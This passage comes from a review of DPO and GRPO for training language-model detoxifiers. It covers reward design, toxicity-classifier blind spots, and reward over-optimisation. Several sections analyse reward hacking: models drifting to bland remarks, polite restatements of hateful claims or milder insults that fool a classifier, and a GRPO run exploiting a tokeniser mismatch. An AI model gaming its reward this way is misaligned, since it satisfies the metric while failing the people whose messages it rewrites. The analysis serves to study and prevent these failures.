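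The similarity limit is hard to set. In Yu and colleagues' sample of 2,186 human rewrites, 317 had a similarity below 0.6. A limit of 0.70 with the same encoder would therefore reject at least one in seven human rewrites, including some good ones. A lower limit would accept rewrites that drop more of the content.

Some systems apply such limits after generation instead of during training. Besides the minimum similarity, Wang requires a fluency of at least 0.70, and accepts no new rewrite if every candidate fails. On 100 test sentences, choosing among three kinds of rewrite this way scored 0.589 on a joint measure, compared with 0.539 for the best single kind. Wang did not test the same choice without the limits, so the gain may come from having more candidates. The system in *Taming the Online Software Engineering Tongue* (2026) shows software developers a suggested rewrite of an offensive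 comment only if its J is at least 0.8. This is strict, because J cannot exceed SIM, and the human rewrites in ParaDetox average only 0.77 on SIM.

Another approach is to judge individual edits. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GRPO for the related task of making arguments more appropriate, with classifiers that assess each edit on criteria including similarity and fluency. This could help with a word like "thoughtful", which has little effect on whole-sentence similarity. If similarity is measured over the whole sentence, all the formulas above would give that rewrite a high reward, because it is harmless and close to the input.

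### Building meaning into DPO pairs

In DPO, any requirement to preserve meaning has to be applied when choosing the preference pairs. Wehner and Fritz ranked candidates by toxicity alone. Ranking the four invented rewrites this way would make the polite remark the chosen text and the abusive copy the rejected one.

Ranking by NonToxic × Sim, much as Rykov and colleagues did, would make the sharper faithful rewrite the chosen text. Their method would rightly make the remark a rejected text, but it would also reject the milder faithful rewrite, whose product is 0.73 against 0.77 for the chosen text. Requiring a minimum gap between the chosen and rejected texts' scores would exclude that pair.

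*Patching LLM Like Software* already uses limits of this kind for toxicity. The chosen response must score at most 0.5, and the chosen and rejected responses must differ by more than 0.3. For rewriting, researchers could also require the chosen text to have a minimum similarity to the original. They could then pair each faithful, harmless rewrite with two rejected texts, one abusive and one harmless but unfaithful.

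The most useful rejected texts are mistakes that the model is likely to make. *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (2024) finds them using a reward R and M, the average probability of a rewrite's tokens under the reference model. The chosen rewrite has the highest M^τ + R, and the rejected one has the highest M^τ − R, where τ controls the influence of M. The rejected text is therefore likely under the model but has a low reward. If R includes a reliable measure of meaning, this method would find fluent rewrites that change what the writer said.

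Since embedding similarity can miss reversals of meaning, researchers could also write reversals deliberately, as Blair and colleagues did to train a better encoder, and use them as rejected texts. For the "dumb comment" example, the rejected text would be the "thoughtful" version and the chosen text would be a polite criticism. Such pairs might carry a higher risk of likelihood displacement, so researchers might also need the remedies described earlier, such as filtering by CHES score.

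## What goes wrong when the reward is a simple toxicity classifier

Every formula for combining rewards depends on the toxicity score, which usually comes from a small classifier. DPO and GRPO push the policy towards text that the classifier rates as harmless, even when that rating is wrong. Some of that text may be hostile in ways the classifier misses, and some may be harmless only because it has almost no content. Both can lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

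### How the reward can rise while rewriting gets worse

We can calculate this for a small case using the exact solution of the shared objective. In the earlier example, the reference model may copy a toxic sentence, write a faithful version or write a bland, unrelated remark. This time the classifier gives the copy a toxicity probability of 1, so the rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1.0, respectively.

| | Toxic copy | Faithful version | Bland remark | Average reward | KL divergence |
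|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.37 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 37% | 46% | 17% | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| β = 0.25 | 4% | 64% | 32% | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.01% | 52% | 48% | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| β = 0.02 | practically 0% | 2% | 98% | 1.00 | 2.18 |

The average reward rises as β falls. The share of faithful rewrites also rises at first, because the toxic copy is disappearing, and peaks at 64% when β is about 0.25. As β falls further, that share drops to 2% while the reward climbs from 0.90 to nearly 1. Tuning β by reward alone would therefore produce a model that almost never rewrites faithfully.

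The odds of the bland remark against the faithful version are

(1/3) · exp(0.1 / β)

so the remark becomes the more likely of the two once β drops below about 0.09. The classifier has made no mistake in this example. The remark really is slightly more harmless, and the reward measures nothing else.

DPO can magnify the gap much further, because a ranking doesn't record its size. If the classifier labels the pairs, the remark is preferred to the faithful version whether the gap is 0.1, as it is here, or 0.9. Reaching a margin of 1.2 at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the remark against the faithful version by exp(12), or about 160,000. At the same β, the exact solution for the classifier's scores multiplies them by only 2.7. Arif and colleagues require a gap of at least 0.3 between paired scores, which would exclude this pair.

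### Over-optimisation in other tasks

Researchers call this pattern reward over-optimisation. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) with measuring it for PPO and for best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It appeared consistently at different KL budgets, so DPO has the problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model.

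*GDRO* (2026) reports a more recent example from image generation, in which people compared pictures from models trained to draw legible text. When a version of GRPO raised the text score to 0.87, people picked its images as the best in quality 17.9% of the time. At a score of 0.95, they picked them only 8.1% of the time, compared with 33.1% for the untrained model. People called the trained models a tie on text accuracy, which the reward was supposed to measure, in 83% of comparisons, so the extra reward brought almost no improvement that they could see.

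*GDRO*'s new training method also reached a reward of 0.87, but people preferred its images for quality 33.8% of the time. Two models with the same reward can therefore differ a lot in quality. This evidence comes from image models, and a detoxifier may behave differently, but its reward curve alone probably won't show whether quality has suffered either.

### Bland, evasive and repetitive text

*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence that toxicity scores favour bland text. The researchers used a classifier to flag toxic replies in a set of conversations. They replaced the flagged replies with synthetic ones, then fine-tuned chatbots on the edited conversations. The replacement was either a single canned reply, which began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", or a reply that a language model had written to suit each conversation.

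With Perspective API as the classifier and DPO as the last step, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chatbot trained on the canned reply gave toxic responses to offensive messages 0.8% of the time, compared with 6.2% when trained on the tailored replies. Selecting by toxicity alone would therefore have favoured the canned reply, even though the tailored replies led to a higher score on an automatic measure of how well a response fits the conversation (0.611 against 0.592). On a second dataset, with subtler kinds of toxicity, training on the tailored replies led to slightly fewer toxic responses, at 7.7% against 8.2%.

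The researchers gave the chatbot its canned reply, so this experiment shows that the reward favors such a reply, not that a model would discover it in training. In detoxification, the closest example of a discovered shortcut is the refusals that persisted when Yu and colleagues applied GRPO without SFT, but those came from earlier safety training. There is better evidence from outside detoxification that models trained on a learned reward can become repetitive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model began nearly all its replies with "Unfortunately", while Llama models showed only mild habits of this kind.

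In rewriting tasks, requiring a minimum similarity to the input, as Wang does, deals with the worst cases. In continuation tasks, a similar check would have to measure whether the response fits the prompt.

### Milder insults in place of obscene ones

A rewriter can also lower its toxicity score by replacing the offending word while leaving the attack in place. Dang and D'Elia give an Italian example in which the writer curses all the readers, calls them losers and ends with an obscene insult. In GemDetox's version, the writer is angry with all of them, still calls them losers and ends by calling them idiots. In two Spanish posts, the system removed the familiar obscenities but missed a regional expression meaning "worthless". About 6.7% of the Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) outputs they read still contained toxic elements because the system caught only some of the several in the input.

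In Hebrew, where many test sentences are about politics, the system sometimes removed political criticism that was not toxic and sometimes left implicit hostility unchanged. The paper attributes both errors to the labels, which combine insults, partisan hate speech and simple disapproval.

These failures come from real detoxification outputs, but a classifier reward did not cause them. GemDetox was trained by supervised fine-tuning, and the scores were used only to choose among three candidates per sentence. Dang and D'Elia suggest DPO and GRPO as next steps because the task has well-defined metrics. Training on those metrics could make this problem worse. The competition counts only explicit toxicity, which excludes sarcasm, coded hate speech and passive aggression, so a model would gain little by removing them.

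The milder insult "idiots" is closer to what the Italian writer meant than a polite expression of regret would be. It might satisfy a platform that only wants to remove obscenities, but it would be a failure for one that wants to protect the people under attack.

### Hostility without offensive words

Some hostile text contains no offensive vocabulary. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on such text, using HateCheck, a suite of short test statements, and its counterparts in ten other languages. One of the five was an XLM-R toxicity classifier from TextDetox, the project behind the detoxification shared tasks. The STA score in those tasks comes from a model of the same type.

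The researchers compared implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, with harmless text that looks hateful, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to reject it. The table gives the results for English. Its last column shows the AUC, except for the keyword list and the annotators. These give only yes-or-no answers, so the column shows their average accuracy on the two kinds of text.

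| | Harmless text flagged | Implicit hate missed | Ability to tell them apart (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 0.43 |
| TextDetox classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7% | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| Individual annotators | – | – | 0.99 |

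Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard are guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether a request is safe. The ordinary classifier barely beat chance. DPO pairs and GRPO advantages depend on how the classifier ranks texts, so changing the cut-off for calling a text toxic would not help. Given one implicitly hateful text and one harmless look-alike, this classifier would rank the hateful one as less toxic about 48% of the time, making it the chosen text in a DPO pair.

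HateCheck is deliberately hard, and most rewrites don't involve such fine distinctions, but training may still favor polite versions of hateful claims. If the input is a hateful claim in crude words, the most faithful polite rewrite makes the same claim in clean words. A similarity term rewards that rewrite for keeping the claim, and a classifier that relies mainly on vocabulary rewards it for dropping the crude words. Preserving the meaning and removing the toxicity conflict for such an input, but the model's scores make it look as if it has done both.

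Cheruvu and colleagues' experiments give some evidence that a trained model produces the kinds of toxic reply its classifier misses. Their second dataset contains three kinds that are hard to recognise without the rest of the conversation: biased opinions about a group, agreement with something toxic the user said, and replies that overlook signs that the user is at risk. The table compares each classifier's recall, which is the share of toxic replies it caught, with the share of the Llama 2 chatbot's responses that were toxic after fine-tuning on tailored replies but before DPO.

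| | OpenAI Moderation: recall | Toxic responses | Perspective: recall | Toxic responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased opinions | 83.7% | 5.9% | 50.5% | 15.0% |
| Agreement with toxic messages | 69.5% | 19.1% | 84.0% | 8.9% |
| Overlooking risk | 36.5% | 34.3% | 19.7% | 31.8% |

For both classifiers, the higher the recall on a category, the less of that toxicity the chatbot produced. The order of biased opinions and agreement reverses between the two classifiers, which suggests that the classifier matters and not just the difficulty of the category. In this setup, the toxic replies that the classifier missed stayed in the training data, so the chatbot imitated them. With GRPO, the model would have to produce such a reply itself before the reward could reinforce it.

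### False alarms on dialect and minority groups

The same classifiers often flag harmless text. The English statements used to test the TextDetox classifier included reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, and neutral mentions of minority groups. Even the smaller Qwen3Guard, a 2025 model, flagged 52% of the reclaimed slurs and about 65% of the replies that rejected hate. Sabadin and colleagues trace the problem through earlier research. Dixon and colleagues (2018) found that a group's name can become a false sign of toxicity if abusive training examples often mention that group. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive.

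Newer filters still have this problem. *Not Safe for All* (2026) rewrote prompts for image generators in several dialects while keeping their meaning. One text filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. But its false alarm rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English, and another filter missed more toxic content when it was written in dialect. So the direction of the bias has to be checked for each classifier and dialect. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of 4,302 posts, Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's moderation service both flagged one post about Asian people that Asian annotators judged non-toxic.

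A classifier's false alarm can lead the model to change the meaning of a text, as in this invented example. Suppose the input is a crude complaint about the noise made by "my gay neighbours", and the model writes two clean versions. One keeps the phrase and gets a similarity of 0.90, but a NonToxic score of only 0.80 because the classifier reacts to the word "gay". The other says "my neighbours" and gets a similarity of 0.80 and a NonToxic score of 0.98. Under Yu and colleagues' reward of 5 × NonToxic + Sim, the first version scores 4.90 and the second 5.70. The second still scores higher when the weight on non-toxicity is 1, or under a gate that requires a similarity of 0.70. Over many such inputs, the model would learn to leave out mentions of minority groups.

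Earlier detoxification methods had this kind of effect. Welbl and colleagues (2021) found in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that lowering automatic toxicity scores made models worse at covering text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Xu and colleagues (2021) reported similar damage in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. Both studies predate DPO and GRPO, but *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) still lists the suppression of legitimate speech about identity as a central ethical concern. The damage is likely with DPO and GRPO too, but it is unmeasured, because neither Yu and colleagues nor Wehner and Fritz reported results by dialect or by the group mentioned. A simple test would be to count how often a neutral group name in the input is missing from the output, before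 and after training.

### Four classifiers that agree

There is also evidence that training against one classifier can lower toxicity more generally. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu et al., 2026) used PPO to train GPT-Neo-2.7B to write harmless continuations of RealToxicityPrompts texts. The reward came from a single hate speech classifier, combined with a KL penalty.

The researchers compared ordinary PPO with versions that learn from only some of the sampled continuations. These versions calculate how each continuation would change the model's weights and leave it out if that change points against the direction that would raise the expected reward. The most selective version decides this separately for each layer, and it reached ordinary PPO's step-80 reward about five times sooner. Because it raised the classifier's score so much faster, it should also have exploited any quirks of the classifier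 sooner.

To test this, Hu and colleagues scored the final models' continuations with four classifiers: the one that supplied the reward, the one they had used for evaluation during training, and two English toxicity classifiers. Under the evaluation classifier, average toxicity was 7.0% after ordinary PPO and 0.7% after the most selective version. Under the reward classifier, the corresponding figures were 0.20% and 0.02%. Toxicity was also roughly ten times lower for the selective version under the two English classifiers. All figures are averages over five training runs.

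Toxicity scores fell on the reward classifier and on the other three classifiers, so the model probably did not learn to hack the reward in this experiment with a trick that fooled only the reward classifier. The result supports the ranking of the methods more strongly than any particular level of toxicity, because the four classifiers' estimates of that level differ by a factor of 30 or more.

The classifiers' agreement is weaker evidence against mistakes they share. One of the four is the reward, and the two English classifiers were both trained on Jigsaw's data. The evaluation classifier is a model for Danish text, which is an odd choice for judging English. Hu and colleagues took it from earlier work. If all four miss polite contempt, they will all score it as harmless. They would also give low toxicity scores to a model that answered every prompt with the same pleasant sentence, and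 the comparison did not measure fluency or relevance.

Separate classifiers for training and testing are still worth having because they require few resources and catch the crudest failures. For example, a mismatch between Yu and colleagues' two classifiers may be why STA stopped rising in their λ sweep. Probes are not automatically an independent check, since those in Wehner and Fritz's experiment were trained on labels from the training classifier.

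### Ensembles and language-model judges

Using several classifiers in the reward, and not just in the evaluation, makes it harder for the policy to gain reward from one classifier's errors. Tian and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024), who found that ensembles of reward models reduce over-optimisation. That study did not cover toxicity, and how much an ensemble would help a detoxifier depends on how often the classifiers make the same mistakes.

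Suppose each classifier misses 42% of implicit hate, as the TextDetox classifier did. If their errors were independent, two classifiers would both miss 18% and four would all miss 3%. If they all missed the same texts, adding classifiers would not reduce the 42%. A cautious ensemble, which treats a text as toxic if any member flags it, also produces more false alarms. If two classifiers each flagged 52% of the harmless look-alikes and their errors were independent, the ensemble would flag 77%.

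A larger language model is a better replacement for the classifier, at least in well-served languages. Averaged over nine of Sabadin and colleagues' eleven languages, the AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both larger guard models. In Arabic it reached only 0.59, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 0.54. (These models judge requests under a broad safety policy, so the researchers were testing them outside their intended use.)

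PolyGuard's high rate of false alarms in English would matter less in a GRPO reward than in a content filter. GRPO compares outputs for the same input, so a classifier that overstates the toxicity of all of them by the same amount does not affect the comparison. A fixed toxicity threshold would work poorly across languages because the scores are not comparable between them. For example, the TextDetox classifier's typical toxicity score for harmless text that resembles toxic text was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

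Cheruvu and colleagues found that ordinary chat models can also classify toxicity without extra training. They showed Llama-2-Chat a conversation, asked whether it would be safe to write the next turn, and used the probability of "no" as the toxicity score. The best versions had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 90.3% on the two datasets, compared with 74.5% for OpenAI's moderation service and 70% for Perspective.

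### A stronger KL penalty

In the three-output example, raising β from 0.02 to 0.25 increases the faithful version's share from 2% to 64%, but also lets 4% of the toxic copies through. Finding the best β requires knowing how many rewrites are faithful, which the classifier doesn't measure. People have to read samples at several values of β, or a separate judge has to score how well the samples preserve meaning.

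The penalty also only slows the drift. At the best β, the bland remark is still three times as common as it was in the reference model. If the reference model already tends to write polite versions of hateful claims, a model that stays close to it will tend to write them too.

There is little direct evidence on how the strength of the penalty affects detoxification. Cheruvu and colleagues found that lowering β in DPO, which weakens the penalty, made their Llama 2 chatbot's responses less toxic and more relevant to the conversation, but raised perplexity. Their preferred texts were sensible replies, so training the model further towards them did not push it towards evasion. A weaker penalty is dangerous mainly when the preferred texts are bad.

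### Weighting rewards by reliability

Tian and colleagues' method, STAR-GRPO, reduces the influence of rewards that a second judge does not support. Each output gets two scores, the training reward and an anchor from another source. If D is the reward minus the anchor, the output's weight is

w = exp( −c · max(0, (D − m) / s − q) )

where m and s are the usual centre and spread of D, q is the discrepancy the method tolerates, and c controls how quickly the weight falls beyond that. In one of their experiments m was 0, s was 0.1, q was 1.645 and c was 2. With these settings, a rewrite that scored 0.95 for non-toxicity from a small classifier and 0.90 from a language-model judge would keep its full weight of 1. If the judge gave it only 0.55, the weight would be 0.009.

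The weights have to be applied before GRPO calculates the advantages. Suppose that three rewrites have the same reward and a fourth has a falsely high one. Ordinary GRPO gives the fourth an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Multiplying the fourth advantage by a weight of 0.009 afterwards nearly eliminates it, but the update still makes the other three rewrites less likely. STAR-GRPO instead uses the weights to calculate the centre of the group's rewards, so the suspicious reward hardly affects it. In this example, the other three advantages would be within 0.003 of zero. If all the outputs in a group are suspicious, the whole update shrinks.

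The method was tested on medical questions with Qwen3-4B. GPT-4o mini supplied the reward by checking answers against a list of criteria, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite supplied the anchor, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used in training, judged the results.

| | GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between them | 0.294 | 0.232 |
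| Criteria that only the reward model credited | 24.6% | 22.0% |

STAR-GRPO earned slightly less reward but scored better with the independent judge, as a remedy for reward hacking should. However, most of the gap remained. In a second experiment, plain GRPO exploited a mismatch in how two models divide text into tokens. Its reward rose from −1.9 to 9.6 while its answers grew to the maximum length, despite a weak KL penalty. STAR-GRPO avoided this, but in that experiment it differed from plain GRPO in the score it optimised as well as in the weighting.

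Nobody has reported results for STAR-GRPO on toxicity, but its formula suggests that it would help with only some of these failures. It could reduce the reward for hostility that the judge detects but the classifier misses. However, it lowers an output's weight only when the reward is higher than the anchor. When a classifier wrongly flags a rewrite in African American English, the reward is lower than the anchor, so the mistake keeps its full weight. Tian and colleagues also prove that comparing two scores cannot reveal an error that shifts both by the same amount. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's data would therefore be a poor anchor for another trained on the same data.

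### Using the classifier only to find bad examples

Optimus, Cheruvu and colleagues' method, is designed to tolerate classifier mistakes. It uses the classifier only to flag toxic replies in the fine-tuning data, and a safety-trained language model writes replacements. The method fine-tunes the chatbot on the repaired data, then applies DPO with each replacement as the chosen text and the flagged reply as the rejected one. The table gives the share of toxic responses from the Llama 2 chatbot on the dataset of subtler toxicity. Fine-tuning on the untreated data gave 59.6%, and fine-tuning on clean data gave 13.1%.

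| Treatment of flagged replies | Llama-2-Chat as classifier | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 44.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% |
| Replaced with tailored replies | 7.6% | 19.5% | 16.9% |
| Replaced, then DPO | 3.2% | 9.7% | 7.7% |

Removing the flagged replies helped little, because the missed ones were enough to teach the chatbot to be toxic. Replacing the flagged replies with synthetic ones and applying DPO gave better results than clean data with all three classifiers, although two of them missed most of the replies that overlooked risk. The replacements mattered as much as DPO. Using DPO without synthetic replies in the fine-tuning data left 30.9% of responses toxic, compared with 3.2% for the full method. Perplexity rose from 5.5 with clean data to about 6.

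They then artificially lowered the classifier's recall for one category at a time. The method tolerates very low recall in a category that makes up a small part of the toxicity. With a recall of only 15% on biased opinions, 13.6% of all responses were toxic, and with the same recall on overlooked risk, 9.8% were. For agreement with toxic messages, the largest category, a recall of 15% left 46% of responses toxic, and even a recall of 45% left 28.3%.

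Classifier errors did much more harm to Xie and colleagues' rewriter, perhaps because of how the classifier was used. Optimus never uses its classifier to establish that a text is good, so a missed example is mostly a lost opportunity. When a classifier's approval is the reward, the model learns to imitate the hostile texts that the classifier misses.

The measured toxicity rates are probably too low, because Cheruvu and colleagues scored the chatbot with another classifier, which they had tuned to avoid false alarms and which caught only about 60% of toxic replies in testing. They also studied conversation, where any sensible reply is acceptable. A rewriter would need replacements that keep the original meaning, so the language model that writes them would already have to be good at detoxification, and someone would have to check that the meaning was preserved.

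## DPO and GRPO compared

DPO and GRPO can learn from the same toxicity classifier. DPO usually trains offline, on pairs built from a fixed set of outputs that the classifier scored beforehand, and the pairs record only which output was better. In GRPO, which trains online, the classifier scores new outputs from the changing policy throughout training, and the size of the score differences affects each update. No published study seems to have trained the same rewriter both ways, so this comparison is based on how the methods work, one direct test involving social bias, and a few tests in more distant fields.

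### What each method does with the scores

Suppose a model responds to a prompt four times, and the classifier rates the responses 0.95, 0.94, 0.60 and 0.10 for non-toxicity. If we rank them as Wehner and Fritz did, DPO uses the first as the chosen text and the last as the rejected text, and the other two are discarded. GRPO uses all four, with advantages of 0.87, 0.85, −0.14 and −1.58. It treats the best two as almost equal, which a preference pair cannot express.

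The timing of sampling probably matters more. DPO's outputs come from the model as it was before training, so if training makes a new kind of output common, the classifier never scores it. GRPO's later groups will contain such outputs, so the classifier can penalise them.

New samples also help GRPO find good outputs that the model rarely writes. Suppose 1% of a model's rewrites turn an insult into a precise complaint. Sampling five rewrites per sentence would produce at least one such rewrite for about 5% of sentences. Yu and colleagues sampled 20 rewrites per sentence over five passes, which would produce at least one for 18% of sentences even if the model never changed. In practice the chance should be higher, because rewarding one such rewrite makes similar ones more likely in later passes.

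Classifier errors can spread in the same way. Suppose instead that 1% of outputs express contempt so politely that the classifier rates them as harmless. Wehner and Fritz's 50,000 responses would include about 500 of these, however long training lasted. Under GRPO, their share of outputs can grow. If it reached 20%, the classifier would rate them as harmless twenty times as often, and GRPO would reinforce them whenever the rest of the group scored lower on average.

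GRPO is therefore more vulnerable to the classifier's mistakes, while DPO is more vulnerable to changes in text that the classifier never scores. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that an imperfect detector in the training loop affected the two methods differently.

DPO also takes less computation to repeat. Each GRPO run needs new rewrites, so Yu and colleagues had to generate roughly 880,000 rewrites to test four values of λ. With DPO, they could have stored one set of rewrites and reranked it for each λ. People can also read and correct stored pairs before training, which is hardly practical with GRPO because it uses outputs within moments of generating them.

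### GRPO with groups of two

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is "secretly" DPO. The link is easiest to see with two outputs and a pass-or-fail reward. If one output passes and the other fails, their advantages are +1 and −1. If both pass or both fail, the advantages are zero. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, a mixed pair moves the policy along

½ · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) / |y⁺| − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) / |y⁻| )

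where |y| is the number of tokens in y. DPO moves it along

β · σ(−m) · ( ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) )

Apart from the division by length, the two updates differ only in how much weight they give the same comparison. Bay and Yearick's formula for larger groups with pass-or-fail rewards has the same form. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves that such an update is a weighted average of pairwise comparisons, with positive weights.

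Wu and colleagues conclude that GRPO works because it contrasts good and bad outputs, and that it does not need a large group to estimate the average reward accurately. Two outputs for the same input tend to have similar gradients, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels much of the random variation. To test this, they trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics with groups of 2 and 16 outputs. Groups of two achieved 98.1% of the average performance of groups of 16, with 12.5% of the outputs and 21% of the training time. The drop in performance was sometimes larger. One small model solved 46.8% of AIME problems from 2025 at least once in 32 attempts when trained with groups of two, compared with 56.4% with groups of 16.

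The equivalence has limits because the two updates weaken for different reasons. In DPO, a pair's weight σ(−m) falls as its margin m grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.23 at a margin of 1.2 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. In GRPO, a mixed pair keeps its full weight, but mixed pairs become rarer as the classifier finds fewer faults. If each output passes with probability p, two outputs get different results with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 50% when half the outputs pass, 24% at the 86% pass rate that Yu and colleagues' Llama model reached after SFT, and 8% at a pass rate of 96%.

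With graded rewards, GRPO's updates may not slow down in this way. In a group of two, any difference in reward gives advantages of +1 and −1, so scores of 0.95 and 0.94 produce as strong an update as 0.95 and 0.10, whereas the advantages of the best two outputs in the group of four above differed by only 0.03. GRPO with groups of two would therefore often learn from noise, as DPO does on unfiltered pairs. Wu and colleagues analyse only pass-or-fail rewards and leave continuous ones to future work. They also omit the KL penalty, whereas DPO's margin includes the reference model.

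The two methods share a weakness. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that some good outputs fail to become more likely under GRPO, or become less likely, much like likelihood displacement in DPO. It traces the problem to particular tokens in the bad outputs, and reducing the influence of those tokens helped substantially. Detoxification could be prone to this problem because a failed rewrite may differ from a good one by a single word.

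### Online DPO

The remaining difference is where the outputs come from, which is partly a matter of choice. Yao et al. argue in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that group-based updates like GRPO's can also use outputs from another policy, with suitable limits on the updates and control over the data. DPO can likewise use new outputs.

In online DPO, the current policy generates two outputs for each input, a judge picks the better one, and the policy takes a DPO step before generating more. In iterative DPO, researchers sample a large set of outputs, rank them, train on the pairs, then repeat the process in further rounds. Both versions let the classifier score outputs that become common during training, but neither accounts for how much better the chosen output is. Three rounds of 50,000 responses would require 150,000 generations, compared with 50,000 for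 offline DPO. Working in rounds also gives people time to check the pairs for changes in meaning that an automatic score would not detect.

### A direct comparison on social bias

Reddy and colleagues came closest to comparing DPO and GRPO directly on toxicity. They trained Phi-2 to write less biased text with DPO, PPO and GRPO. For PPO and GRPO, they used their own reward model. For DPO, they used the IPO loss and a fixed set of preference pairs, most of them written by larger language models. They also tested online DPO on Phi-2 and repeated the main comparison on Llama 3.2 3B.

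| | Before training | DPO (IPO) | Online DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0261 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Phi-2, toxicity on BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0290 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Phi-2, accuracy on BBQ | 0.2750 | 0.2823 | 0.2758 | 0.2996 | 0.3123 |
| Llama, toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0368 | 0.0352 | – | 0.0379 | 0.0276 |
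| Llama, accuracy on BBQ | 0.4869 | 0.4827 | – | 0.4865 | 0.4715 |

BOLD asks the model to continue text about people of different races, genders and religions. The BBQ questions are ambiguous, and the right answer is always that there isn't enough information to tell. GRPO reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by 30% for Phi-2 and 25% for Llama, compared with 17% and 4% for DPO. GRPO's lead over DPO on Phi-2 was statistically significant on all three tests in the table.

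Reddy and colleagues attribute this lead to comparison within groups, but the methods also used different training data. Nearly half of DPO's pairs were continuations of online comments. The instructions for writing them banned profanity and slurs, and even the worse continuation in each pair was not supposed to be highly toxic. DPO's training data therefore contained little of the open hostility that RealToxicityPrompts measures, while GRPO's reward model scored whatever Phi-2 wrote.

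The size of GRPO's lead over DPO also depends on the reward model. When the researchers replaced theirs with an existing model that scores stereotypes, GRPO's toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts was 0.0223. This was still below DPO's 0.0234, but the lead was less than a third of its original size.

Online DPO did worse than offline DPO on both toxicity tests, so new samples from a small model are evidently not always more useful than pairs written by stronger models. The three main methods shared one learning rate, which may have suited GRPO better than the others.

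Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts fell as group size increased, from 0.0242 with groups of two to 0.0198 with groups of four and 0.0115 with groups of eight. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' result, but the reward here was graded, and using groups of two discards how much the two rewards differ. Groups of eight also produced four times as much text to learn from as groups of two. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that larger groups improved accuracy even in arithmetic, on the number puzzle Countdown, but required more computation.

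Bias and toxicity are both subjective, and a small model can supply the reward for either. But either can occur without the other, as when a polite sentence contains a stereotype. In the Llama results, GRPO lowered toxicity but made answers to the BBQ questions worse. Good results on bias are therefore only moderate evidence about toxicity.

These results are even weaker evidence about rewriting, since the model had no original message to preserve. Given the comment "We have a jihadist in the WH", the GRPO model continued with a remark about a friend who used to be in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues count this as a good way to avoid a harmful premise, but a rewriter that produced the same remark would have lost the meaning of the comment. They did not measure whether continuations stayed relevant. Their check for lost knowledge was accuracy on TruthfulQA, which was the same after DPO as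 after GRPO.

### Why results from separate papers cannot be ranked

Researchers have had practical reasons for not comparing DPO and GRPO. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) used GRPO to train models of up to 14 billion parameters for several safety goals, but cites limited resources as the reason it did not fully compare GRPO with PPO or DPO. Kozlovskiy, Tantry and colleagues (2025) left reinforcement learning methods out of their competition entry, *SVATS at PAN 2025 TextDetox*, because earlier work on similar problems had shown limited gains.

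DPO cut the share of toxic responses by 52% in Wehner and Fritz's experiment. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the share of Llama's outputs that failed the toxicity test was 71% lower with GRPO than with SFT alone. These figures do not show that GRPO is better, because the experiments used different models, tasks and tests. The first figure is for a 1-billion-parameter model replying to abusive comments, tested with the classifier that had labelled its preference pairs. The second is for an 8-billion-parameter model rewriting sentences, tested with a separate classifier. The checks on meaning differed even more, since one study measured perplexity and the other measured similarity to the input.

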